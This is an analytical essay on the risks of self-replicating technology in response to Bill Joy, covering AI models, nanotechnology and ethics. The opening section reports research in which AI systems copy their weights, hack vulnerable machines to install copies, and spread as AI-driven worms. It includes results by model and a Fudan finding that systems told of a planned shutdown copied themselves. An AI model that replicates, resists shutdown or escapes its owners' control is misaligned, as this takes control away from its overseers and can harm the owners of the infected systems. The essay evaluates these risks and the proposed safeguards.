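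Computer worms fit much of the argument that copying leads to loss of control. They multiply without help, one release can do as much harm as a thousand, and they can spread faster than people can react. But they have never come close to threatening humanity, because they can run only on vulnerable computers, and not many lives depend on what most of those computers do.

### Teaching AI systems to copy themselves

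An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Copying the weight files to another suitable computer, along with the software to run them, creates a second working model without any new training. Researchers have therefore tested whether a model can carry out the whole process itself.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) asked two AI systems at Fudan University to copy themselves on the computer they were already using. The system using a model from Meta succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and the one using a model from Alibaba succeeded in 9. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model by mistake. The computer already held all the necessary files and had room for a second copy, so the test showed that the systems could install software but did not show that they could spread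 to other computers.

The Fudan team then tested 32 AI systems and reported the results in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Eleven copied themselves to a device they could access, including one whose model was small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 percent with a model of 14 billion weights to 70 percent with one of 123 billion.

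RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, divides replication into separate skills. A model must obtain its weights, gain access to a computer, install itself there and stay there. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 tests. By the summer of 2025 two models had exceeded 60 percent, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They were better at getting money and computers than at installing themselves and staying there.

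These scores overstate how likely a model is to complete the whole process. If it succeeded 60 percent of the time at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four only 13 percent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world. *SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, found that models had trouble keeping track of earlier information and making decisions together.

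In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, instructed models to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Qwen, an open model that anyone can download, copied itself. The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

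| Model | Release | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when the model did not refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

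In a further test, the Qwen model started in Canada with a single instruction and copied itself to the United States, then to Finland, then to India. Each copy made the next without human help. The researchers stopped the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Air and colleagues made the test much easier than a real attack. Each computer had no layers of defense and one simple weakness, which the model knew where to find. The computers also had the powerful graphics processors that AI models need, which few computers on the Internet have. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly." He also thought a company with even moderate monitoring would notice someone moving 100 gigabytes of weights each time.

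The tests measure how often an attack succeeds when there is a target, but not how many targets a copy would find. Their success rates therefore don't give the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies each copy makes. In the third link of another chain, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. At that rate, each copy would have to find and attack about 17 suitable computers before anyone shut it down for R to reach 1. At 33 percent, it would have to find and attack about three.

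*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, driven by an AI model, that spread through an isolated network of varied machines. Single attacks often failed, but other copies kept attacking until one succeeded. Older worms usually relied on a few weaknesses chosen in advance, whereas a model can look for a different weakness in each computer. A worm driven by a model could therefore reach many more computers.

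Nearly all these systems copied themselves because someone told them to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The Fudan team reported cases in which a system working on something else learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instructions, but the researchers had set up the situation to test for this. Joy's argument depends little on whether a model copies itself spontaneously, because a person can instruct it to. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a processor for the smaller Qwen models at one or two dollars an hour.

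### Copies without evolution

Joy expected robots to make "evolved copies" of themselves. Copying a file of model weights produces an exact duplicate, so natural selection has no differences to work on. Hintze therefore built tiny language models that reproduce by writing out a short program, which builds and trains the offspring. The offspring learns to write out the same program. The program serves as both instructions and text to copy, like von Neumann's tape.

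Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, and every error was fatal, which fits von Neumann's remark about random mutations. When Hintze added text that the computer ignored, a harmless error appeared in that text, and later generations inherited it. In other experiments the models copied their weights with small random changes. Many populations died out, and in twelve of them a mutation switched off all further mutation and then spread.

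This kind of reproduction works badly for larger models. Hintze had a small commercial model train a new one on its own output for about two days on a rented processor. On standard tests, the new model beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. A capable model might instead design a better successor, but that would be self-improvement rather than reproduction.

### Hardware that other people own

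An AI model can copy itself but cannot make another computer to run the copy, whereas a bacterium makes a whole new bacterium from food. If two copies of a model share a fully used processor, each runs at about half speed. Copying therefore increases what the models can do only if they get more hardware, which someone already owns, pays to power and can switch off.

The supply of suitable computers limits how far the copies can spread, which Joy does not consider. Air and colleagues report that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make and that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. At one generation an hour, even if each copy made an average of only 1.1 new ones, the newest generation would in theory contain more than eight billion copies after ten days. In practice the copies would run out of suitable computers long before that, as the Slammer worm did. Hintze expects that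 the secret spread of a large model would be easy to detect for now because it needs so much computing power, though cheaper hardware or better methods may change this.

Capable models are getting smaller, and in October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones could complete the whole process of copying themselves in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, described the threat as "less novel than it seems." In 2016 a worm called Mirai took over about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices. Owners rarely check such devices,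 so copies there might last much longer than in a data center.

Copies could also rent computers instead of breaking into them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes programs that earn digital money, buy space on commercial servers and start new programs there. The researchers tested them on replicas of the Bitcoin payment network and a market for servers. R exceeds 1 for such a program only if each copy earns enough, before it fails, to pay for its own server and more than one successor. The growth could end if customers stopped paying or server companies refused to sell.

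The owner of many infected computers, such as a hospital, can disconnect any one of them, but disconnecting them all at once could disrupt its work. Copies that did useful work would be even harder to remove if, as Kaczynski argued, people come to depend on machines. Each copy of an AI model could also do more kinds of harm than an ordinary worm, because it can write programs, deceive people and make plans.

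AI models come close to Joy's description in how fast they copy and how many people can release them. Unlike gray goo and engineered germs, they run on machines that people make, power and repair. They could end that dependence only if they also ran the mines, power stations and chip factories, and so took what Joy called the "small step" to a robot species.

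## Proposals to keep replicators under control

An AI model that copies itself still depends on computers that people own and can switch off. Several proposals would build a similar dependence into other replicators. Other proposals are based on the assumption that some replicators will escape, and would destroy them or make their surroundings less hospitable. A safeguard that works against accidents may fail if someone wants the replicator to spread, or if the replicator changes as it copies itself.

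### A rare ingredient

According to Max More's reply to Joy for the Extropy Institute, Eric Drexler has long recommended designing molecular machines that soon stop working unless people feed them an essential ingredient that is uncommon in nature. Freitas and Merkle call this the vitamin architecture. It deliberately keeps closure low. A replicator in a factory can copy itself freely, but one that escapes has only the supply of the ingredient it carries. If that is enough for eight copies, it and its descendants can make no more than eight in total. The harm from an accident then depends on the amount released, as it does with a bomb.

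Making replicators depend on a particular ingredient contains them only while that ingredient stays scarce outdoors. If the replicators proved useful, factories in many places would stock the ingredient, and some would spill it.

A replicator that can mutate might also lose its need for the ingredient. Requiring two unrelated ingredients would make this kind of escape much less likely. Suppose one copy in a million loses its need for any given ingredient. Among a billion copies, about a thousand would no longer need a given ingredient, but there would be only about one chance in a thousand that even one copy needed neither. This calculation fails inside a factory that supplies both ingredients, because a copy that no longer needs one of them does as well there as any other. Its descendants can multiply until one of them loses the need for the other ingredient too.

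Making a replicator depend on extra ingredients protects much less against deliberate misuse. Someone who wants it to spread can design it without those requirements or remove them one at a time, as someone could with mirror bacteria that depend on a laboratory nutrient.

### The broadcast architecture

Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture makes replicators depend on outside information. A central computer holds the plans and sends out one simple instruction at a time, such as to move an arm one nanometer to the left. Vast numbers of tiny constructors carry out each instruction together. Freitas and Merkle describe Merkle's early version, in which the instructions travel as sound and a chemical fuel powers the constructors. In von Neumann's terms, only the constructor multiplies, while the tape stays in a computer that people control.

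The constructors can be small and simple because they do not have to store or interpret plans. Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because a constructor can do nothing on its own. It also partly answers Joy's complaint, in his Washington Post interview, that replicators are very difficult to recall. Turning off the transmitter would not remove the existing constructors, but it would stop them from making more.

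Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, supported a ban on machines that carry the instructions for their own replication. He noted that living things cannot use the broadcast architecture. As Freitas and Merkle explain, they carry their own plans in every cell. Something similar to broadcasting happens inside a cell, where DNA sends out chemical messages and up to ten million ribosomes build the proteins the messages specify. A virus multiplies by adding its own messages, which the ribosomes also follow. A person with a transmitter could take over molecular constructors in the same way, unless the constructors accepted only encrypted instructions. The physicist Freeman Dyson wondered whether cells had evolved a form of encryption against viruses.

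Of all the design limits, this one protects best against accidents and evolution. A constructor that drifts out of the transmitter's range stops copying. If a constructor with a bent arm builds a faulty copy, the fault does not enter the plans, so there is very little inherited variation for natural selection to act on. However, one wrong instruction from the central computer would reach every constructor at once. Protection against malice depends on who controls the transmitter and on how hard it would be for an attacker to give each constructor its own computer and plans.

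### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, included both ideas in a set of guidelines. According to Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), Drexler, Merkle and others began work on the guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay appeared.

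The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. In other words, their reproduction number (R) outdoors should be zero. Freitas and Merkle list further safeguards from an early version:

| Safeguard | What it would do | What it would not do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted plans | Scramble the plans after any copying error, so that a mutant could build nothing | Stop a designer who holds the key from changing them |
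| Termination date | Make devices stop working on a set date | Limit copying before that date |
| Control signals that run through the whole device | Prevent broken-off parts from working by themselves | Stop an intact device |
| Audit trail | Help investigators trace a replicator to its source | Prevent its release |

Encrypting a replicator's plans is the most direct defense against evolution. Von Neumann's machine could pass on a mutation in the description of its extra device, D, but if its plans were encrypted, every such mutation would be fatal.

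In a discussion of the guidelines in May 2000, Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful. Insurance could pay for a small accident, but no company could cover the loss of the biosphere. In a note to his essay, Joy had quoted a similar point about legal liability from David Forrest, who had written on regulating nanotechnology.

The drafters took encouragement from the recombinant DNA rules that biologists had adopted in the 1970s, under which privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted their plans for review. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle, became the first corporate supporter of the Foresight guidelines in June 2000. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and defenses, but the final law required only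 a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. By 2006 the guidelines had become scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5.

Others wanted firmer limits. Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, though not on simulating them. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes Drexler's "limited assembler system," which would let people use machines that make approved products but cannot copy themselves.

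Max More accepted that such limits could reduce accidents, but thought developers who were "less cautious or less benevolent" would refuse them. Jacobstein similarly conceded that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would still leave the 0.01 percent who ignored it. Those few people matter far more when the technology can replicate. If 0.01 percent of bomb makers ignored a ban, they would do roughly 0.01 percent of the damage, but a single developer who released a replicator with an R above 1 could do as much damage as if there were no ban.

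Max More concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster, to have the best defenses. That follows only if faster research helps defenders more than attackers. The research could instead give attackers methods to copy, as Matthew Meselson feared the American germ-weapons program would.

### Drexler's active shield

An active shield would not need every developer's cooperation. This immune system for the biosphere, an idea Joy takes from Drexler, would attack dangerous replicators whether they escaped or were released on purpose. It would have to detect even stealthy replicators at very low concentrations, according to *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*.

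Joy compares such shields to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a defense against nuclear missiles. He quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defenses might let through only a few percent of the missiles but that a shield for the whole country was "nonsense." The comparison is partly misleading, because 5 percent of the missiles would do 5 percent of the damage, while a shield that destroys 95 percent of replicators before they can copy themselves will end any outbreak in which each would otherwise make fewer than 20 copies on average. Very fast machines could exceed that limit. One that copied itself every 100 seconds for an hour would make 36 copies.

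Joy's main objection is that "nothing could prevent" the shield from attacking the biosphere, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. This claim is too strong, and he gives no argument for it. But even a modest chance of such an attack would be unacceptable if the shield could do as much harm as the replicators.

Such an attack could happen by accident if the shield mistook a harmless organism or a useful machine for an invader. The research Freitas recommended included ways to tell invaders from harmless things. Jacobstein concedes that "sophisticated technologists" could also deliberately reprogram a defensive system to attack itself. If the defenders could copy themselves, they might evolve, because a line that stopped following its instructions but kept copying could leave more descendants than one that still followed them.

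Jacobstein replies that natural immune systems are imperfect too, yet evolution has developed them over millions of years. He recommends several layers of security and constant improvement. But when an immune system kills one animal, the rest of the species survives and can keep evolving. People would be testing the shield on the only biosphere they have.

Freitas preferred defenders that could not copy themselves. These would be less dangerous because they could not multiply or pass changes on to descendants. A mistake could still be disastrous, because he wanted enough of them to inspect every plant and animal cell. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, however, Kurzweil said over dinner that people would still need self-replicating assemblers to defend against malicious ones.

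### Early detection

A fixed number of defenders can win only if they start early, so Freitas puts great weight on detection. He gives a condition for stopping a population of replicators from growing:

G ≥ (d/τ) × B

Here B is the total mass of the attackers, G is the total mass of the defenders, d is the time a defender takes to find and disable one attacker, and τ is the time an attacker takes to copy itself. If d is 10 seconds and τ is 100 seconds, one ton of defenders can hold back ten tons of attackers. If the defenders arrive ten doublings later, or about 17 minutes, they will need to weigh about a thousand tons.

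Freitas expects d to be much shorter than τ. That is plausible in the middle of a swarm, but when attackers are rare, a defender spends most of its time searching.

Freitas recommended watching the Earth's surface continuously with infrared satellites, because fast replicators would give off a lot of heat. Detecting slower ones would require direct sampling of land, sea and air. Replicators that escaped by accident should be the easiest to find, because nobody would have designed them to hide.

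A deliberate attack would be harder to detect. Freitas describes one in which the replicators multiply quietly, then stop and begin to destroy. While they are multiplying, the defenders have three advantages. They can prepare in advance, they do not have to copy themselves while they fight, and breaking a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction begins, only the advance preparation is still fully effective. To show why timing matters, Freitas calculates how long tiny robots would take to kill a person by drilling through the body. About 40 grams could do it in a second, but a milligram would need about 60 years.

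Detection also selects for replicators that evade it, since those the sensors miss leave more copies. Looking for human attackers means watching people. Kurzweil accepted that defense would require computer-assisted surveillance by the police, and thought balancing it against privacy would be a profound challenge.

According to Freitas and Merkle, Joy replied to Freitas in late 2000 that any such nanoshield appeared "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it." His objection applies to the defenders, not to the search for replicators, because satellites and soil samples cannot attack the biosphere. But if the system only raised an alarm, people would have to decide what to do, and with replicators doubling every 100 seconds they would have very little time. Letting machines decide would be faster but would increase the danger that Joy feared.

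Freitas and Merkle argue that blocking work on defenses would leave people helpless against anyone who built attackers anyway. They report that by late 2003 Joy wanted to "give the good guys a head start," and they treat this as an admission. The remark suggests that he had come to see the problem as a race, though slowing the other side down can also provide a head start.

### Computer viruses as a test case

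Kurzweil took comfort from the response to computer viruses. When this new kind of replicator first appeared, people feared that it would destroy the networks it spread through, but he wrote that the "immune system" that developed against it had been largely effective. He put the damage at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks, though he did not show how he reached that figure.

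Ray Kurzweil expected the objection that computer viruses are rarely deadly, and argued that this strengthened his case. Because these viruses do not usually kill, more people are willing to release them, and defenders are fairly relaxed. The response to replicators that could kill on a large scale, he argued, would be "vastly more intense."

Some evidence supports him. Health workers eradicated smallpox, and scientists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria before anyone had made them. The damage from later worms doesn't clearly overturn his figure either. If computers were worth $10 trillion a year to the world, NotPetya's $10 billion cost would be a tenth of one percent of that benefit.

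But a low average cost is not very reassuring if a single failure could be irreversible. Defenders against computer viruses often get a copy of a virus from its first victims, work out how to block it and send out an update, and owners then repair the infected machines. Companies could reinstall their computers after NotPetya, but nobody could bring back people or forests destroyed by a physical replicator.

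Many virus writers were also less hostile than a mass murderer would be. Freitas and Merkle quote the journalist Clive Thompson, who found that some writers immediately sent each new virus to antivirus companies so they could block it if anyone released it. One writer kept his virus-writing computer off the Internet so no virus could escape by accident.

The danger would remain even if Kurzweil is right that fewer people would release a deadly replicator and that others would fight it harder. If ten people tried instead of ten thousand, and defenders had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, there would still be almost a 10 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Defenders might also be too slow, however hard they worked. The Slammer worm spread too fast for anyone to respond, and a new vaccine usually takes months or years to develop. Unlike an ordinary computer virus, a germ can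 also evolve resistance to a vaccine or drug without anyone modifying it.

### Changing the environment

Brown and Duguid argue that people can limit a replicator by changing the environment it depends on, even if they cannot change the replicator itself. The escaped seaweed *taxifolia* spread because it had found a suitable place to live with no predators. The species it threatened were mostly other seaweeds, which, unlike people, could not organize against it.

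Societies have long limited the spread of disease through hand washing, rules against spitting in public, sanitary codes and systems for reporting infections. A central strategy against AIDS was to change the practices that spread the virus. Computer users can disconnect from a network or shut down their machines. No single measure has to be enough. Three independent measures that each prevented 40 percent of infections would together leave about 22 percent, which would reduce an R of 4 to 0.86.

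Brown and Duguid also point out that the connections that spread a threat can help stop it. The Internet quickly carries both viruses and their cures. Laboratories watch one another, which makes leaks less likely and easier to trace, and also spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. Brown and Duguid want new institutions to strengthen these responses, like those Americans created after industrialization and the atomic bomb.

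This argument is more convincing about accidents than about malice. In a note, Brown and Duguid accept that individuals who cut themselves off from society, as Kaczynski did, can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole." Kaczynski's bombs did not threaten society as a whole, but Joy's point is that someone with a replicator might.

Public pressure does not always make replication safer, either. Brown and Duguid cite Monsanto, which had to suspend research on sterile seeds, as an example of society restraining biotechnology. Whatever the merits of the protests, a crop that spreads only by seed cannot spread if its seeds are sterile, so the pressure held back a biological version of the limits that Drexler and Merkle wanted for machines.

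Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, had also described warnings like Joy's as "self-unfulfilling prophecies." They thought Thomas Malthus and the novelist H. G. Wells had alarmed people into action and so helped to prevent the disasters the two men predicted. Their longer reply to Joy gives little support for this claim about Malthus, because it does not attribute the better harvests or smaller families to his warning.

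Malthus proposed making the conditions of the poor so unbearable that they would stop having children, and Brown and Duguid say his predictions provided a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. They fear that exaggerating the dangers of new technology could likewise make civil liberties seem "an expendable luxury."

They admit that changing natural environments also does harm. DDT worked against malaria-carrying insects but did long-term damage to other species. Cancer is hard to treat because doctors must make the body hostile to the tumor without destroying the body. Societies have sometimes turned living environments into deserts and dust bowls. Evolution can also undo the benefit, as with the DDT-resistant mosquitoes Joy mentions.

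Brown and Duguid expect the first artificial replicators to be weak and easy to control, which amounts to denying that R will exceed 1. This expectation does not cover engineered organisms, and they offer it only for the present and "probably for a good while into the future." Their seaweed example is a reason not to rely on controlled surroundings. Some scientists suspect that the Mediterranean variety is a mutant whose genes were changed by ultraviolet light in aquariums, so captivity may have helped produce the form that escaped.

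The rest of the argument does answer Joy. It is that people can bring R back down if it rises above 1, which contradicts his premise that no defense will work in time. But this requires people to act fast enough and to be able to live without whatever they take away from the replicator. They can stop cholera by keeping sewage out of drinking water, and they can stop a computer worm by disconnecting computers for a while. They could not remove the nutrients that mirror bacteria might use in soil and in living bodies. Gray goo would feed on the things people were trying to save. They could clear a strip of land to stop it, as firefighters do, but replicators that drifted on the wind would cross the gap.

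## Ethicists on an unbounded and uncertain danger

Nobody can measure the reproduction number (R) of a replicator that doesn't exist, or test a defense against it. So the people deciding whether to allow the research face a danger that might kill everyone, and they don't know how likely it is. Philosophers disagree about what those people should do, and only some of the philosophers' arguments depend on self-replication.

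### From possible extinction to restraint

Joy asks whether people should "proceed with great caution" if extinction is "a likely, or even possible, outcome" of their technology. By the end of his essay he has moved from caution to relinquishment. He never sets out the reasoning in order, but it seems to be this:

1. Developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) carries a high risk of human extinction.
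2. Extinction would be far worse than going without what the technologies offer, which he sums up as "yet more knowledge and yet more things."
3. Neither escape into space nor defensive shields would remove the risk.
4. Relinquishment would remove it, or greatly reduce it.
5. So people should give up the technologies that are too dangerous.

Joy relies on two estimates for the first premise. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving. Leslie's figure covers every cause over about five centuries, a period Joy doesn't mention. A 30 percent risk spread evenly over that period would be about 7 percent a century. Kurzweil's phrase could mean 51 percent or 95. Neither man estimated the danger from replicators separately.

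Even a reliable estimate of the total risk would not be enough, because the decision depends on how much relinquishment would lower it. Relinquishment is worth its cost if

(p₁ − p₂) × L > B

Here p₁ is the chance of extinction if development goes ahead, p₂ is the chance if people try to stop it, L is the loss from extinction, and B is the benefit they would give up. Joy gives figures for p₁ but not for p₂.

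The inequality applies to any technology that might wipe people out. Self-replication supports Joy's third premise, since copies may spread faster than a shield can destroy them. It also affects L, because copies could reach people far from the original accident.

### Pascal's Wager

In his reply for the Extropy Institute, Max More compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, but that belief was still the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and may bring eternal happiness, while unbelief risks eternal damnation for little gain. More agrees that relinquishment would be right if it required little sacrifice and drastically reduced the chance of extinction, but he complains that Joy "loads the dice" by assuming both.

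More puts the chance that worldwide relinquishment would succeed at practically zero. He expects partial relinquishment to disarm responsible people and leave the technologies to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition." In that case p₂ would be larger than p₁, and the enormous loss would count against relinquishment. If either choice could lead to the extreme outcome, the size of that outcome is not enough to decide between them. Critics of Pascal similarly argue that a different god might punish people who believed only for the reward.

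The comparison with Pascal's wager is partly unfair to Joy. Pascal's argument is supposed to work however small the chance that God exists, because the reward is infinite. The loss Joy fears is finite, as More concedes when he says that extinction is not as bad as eternity in Hell, and the chances Joy quotes are large. If those estimates are sound, he doesn't need an infinite loss. But nobody has a sound estimate for gray goo, and on that danger Joy's argument is much closer to Pascal's.

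More adds that he might reject relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival, because he values the search for knowledge and human progress above mere survival. This is a weak reason to risk extinction, which would end the search too. It would make sense only if something that valued knowledge outlived us, and gray goo would not value knowledge.

### The people a ban would leave untreated

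Joy expects genetic engineering to provide treatments for most diseases, and thinks the three technologies together could significantly extend the average lifespan. But when he weighs the benefits against extinction, he mentions knowledge, possessions and near immortality, and leaves out the patients who would be treated.

Max More lists cancer, heart disease, birth defects, Parkinson's disease and chronic pain among the problems the technologies could help address. He describes aging and death as a "serial extinction" that people accept because it happens one person at a time.

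More than 50 million people die each year. If the new technologies could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 250 million deaths that could have been prevented, equal to about 4 percent of the six billion people alive in 2000. Among people then alive, the delay would on average save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about four percentage points.

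The benefits lost to a ban depend on what it covers. More's examples include implants that restore hearing and sight, which don't copy themselves. Factories that stay dependent on people could provide most of the benefits of molecular machines. A ban on everything that replicates would sacrifice a great deal, including the engineered bacteria that make insulin in closed tanks, but a ban on artificial replicators that can live outdoors would sacrifice far less. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria made a similar distinction, which leaves chemists free to make mirror drugs. More's objection applies in full to gene drives, because a drive can suppress malaria only by spreading through wild mosquitoes.

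In *Science, Nanotechnology, and Responsibility*, Phoenix (2002) argued that it was too early to ban anything. Nanotechnology was still basic science, he wrote, and nobody could predict which parts might be dangerous. He concluded that limits on research would increase ignorance and reduce the benefits "without decreasing risk." That last claim doesn't follow, because if nobody can tell which research is dangerous, limiting it might still reduce the risk.

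John Weckert, an Australian philosopher who works on the ethics of computing, also considered whether research should be halted. *Lilliputian Computer Ethics* (Weckert, 2002) covers nanotechnology and quantum computing together. In a conference abstract with the same title, he quotes Joy's warning about self-replication and says that a halt to research "may be extravagant," given the promised benefits to medicine, the environment and computing. He still wants to examine what controls might be justified and to put more emphasis on researchers' responsibility for what they make.

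Weckert's argument assumes that people can manage harms as they appear, and most of the harms he considers are of that kind. Tiny sensors and vast databases would threaten privacy, machines that behave like people might have moral rights, and implants and virtual reality might blur the lines between human and machine and between real and unreal. None of these requires a machine that copies itself. Legislators can amend a privacy law that doesn't work, but people would have no chance to correct their mistake if a runaway replicator killed them. Weckert gives good reasons not to halt work on smaller computers, but they do little to answer Joy's main fear.

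### When one escape is enough

Joy could reply to More that extinction is irreversible. People would die while the cure was delayed, but extinction would prevent the cure from ever arriving and eliminate everyone who might have lived later. If another 600 billion people would otherwise be born, lowering the chance of extinction by just 0.04 percentage points would be enough to justify the ten-year delay. Philosophers dispute whether people who may never exist should count in this calculation, but even those who exclude them can accept that extinction is permanent.

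Replication strengthens this reply because a single escape may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 100 laboratories work with a dangerous replicator, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting it out each year. The chance of at least one escape is about 10 percent a year and 86 percent over 20 years. If each escape did limited harm, people could learn from the first few and make the laboratories safer, but they would have no such chance if the first one killed everybody.

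In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) writes that leaky regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that with nanobots that replicate in nature "even a single breach could be terminal." A leaky ban could still greatly reduce the risk. If 99 of the 100 laboratories obeyed it, the chance of an escape over 20 years would fall from 86 percent to 2 percent, unless the remaining laboratory was far more careless or hostile than the others. More's case against partial relinquishment depends on the remaining laboratory being that careless or hostile.

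### Bostrom's existential risks

Bostrom, who discussed his paper with Joy, classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He counts a stolen car as a personal, endurable risk and genocide as a local, terminal one. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential."

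He divides existential risks into four kinds. By "posthuman" he means a later stage in which people or their successors have far greater abilities than anyone has now.

| Kind | What happens | Example with artificial replicators | Example without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bang | A sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life | Nanobots eat the biosphere | An asteroid hits the Earth |
| Crunch | People survive but can never become posthuman | None | A world government stops progress for good |
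| Shriek | A posthuman world realizes only a narrow part of what is desirable | None | One selfish uploaded mind takes control |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually loses what people value | Self-copying minds evolve to drop everything but growth | Aliens slowly conquer it |

Bostrom lists the bangs roughly in order of probability, though he offers the order mainly as a basis for discussion. He puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, an engineered germ fifth and accidental gray goo sixth. Nuclear war and a badly programmed superintelligence also rank above the germ. His subjective opinion is that it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 percent.

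His basic argument would hold even if none of these risks involved self-replication. People can't learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves no survivors, so they must act beforehand. Countries and companies will also tend to spend too little on protection, because everyone benefits whether or not they pay.

Copying matters more in Bostrom's policy proposals. He imagines that one laboratory has built an assembler and that others are close behind. Designs for a destructive nanobot may already be on the Internet, and a defense is much harder to build than the nanobot. He argues that somebody would eventually release one, so nations should restrict the use of assemblers until they have a defense and, as a last resort, use force against any country that refuses to cooperate. This argument depends on both wide access and a replicator that nobody can stop after one release, and a government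 that used force when either assumption was wrong would have started a needless war.

Bostrom doubts that bans can permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential. He recommends "differential technological development," which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He thinks the order in which technologies are developed matters, whereas Max More wanted open societies to develop all of them faster.

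Bostrom suggests a moral rule of thumb he calls Maxipok, which is to maximize the chance of an "okay outcome," meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He rejects the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case, because some risk of extinction remains whatever people do, and people who assumed the worst would just enjoy the time they had left. Maxipok avoids part of More's objection, since it compares the chance of disaster from going ahead with the chance from holding back, and may favor going ahead. But it does little for More's patients, because taken strictly it would put a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction ahead of any number of cures.

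Bostrom's definition also gives a reason against very broad relinquishment. If people permanently gave up technological progress, they might survive and still suffer an existential disaster, which he would classify as a crunch. A ban on one kind of free-living replicator would not cause such a disaster.

His whimper involves replicators quite differently from gray goo, and it depends on natural selection as well as copying. Minds running on computers could copy themselves almost instantly. Those that spent some of their resources on play or other "hobbies" would grow more slowly than those that spent everything on growth, and might eventually die out. This could happen without anyone making a mistake or intending harm.

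### Losing control by design

Joy's disasters begin with an accident or an attack. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) predict that people will lose control of their creations "neither by error nor by terror" but "by design," as researchers deliberately start processes they cannot control.

Dupuy and Grinbaum start from John von Neumann's conjecture that organization can increase above a certain threshold of complexity but can only decay below it. He also supposed that, at this threshold, a thing becomes simpler than any full description of what it can do, so its builder could describe how it is made but could not predict everything it would do. Dupuy and Grinbaum expect engineers who want to imitate life to aim for this condition, and to know they have succeeded when their creations surprise them.

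Dupuy and Grinbaum base their argument on complexity and self-organization rather than copying. They write that it applies even without Drexler's assemblers, and that self-replicating machines may never arrive. They do mention prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, as evidence that self-replication does not require DNA. Joy had used a peptide to make much the same point.

But a creation can surprise its makers and still be controllable. A plant breeder cannot predict exactly how a seedling will turn out but can still pull it up. In Dupuy and Grinbaum's own example, Israeli scientists built transistors in 2003 by using DNA to position carbon nanotubes. The DNA gave the scientists control over where the parts went, and the transistors could not spread. Copying could turn a surprise into a loss of control, because there might be too many copies to remove by the time people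 noticed the problem. The argument is therefore more convincing about replicators than about complex systems in general.

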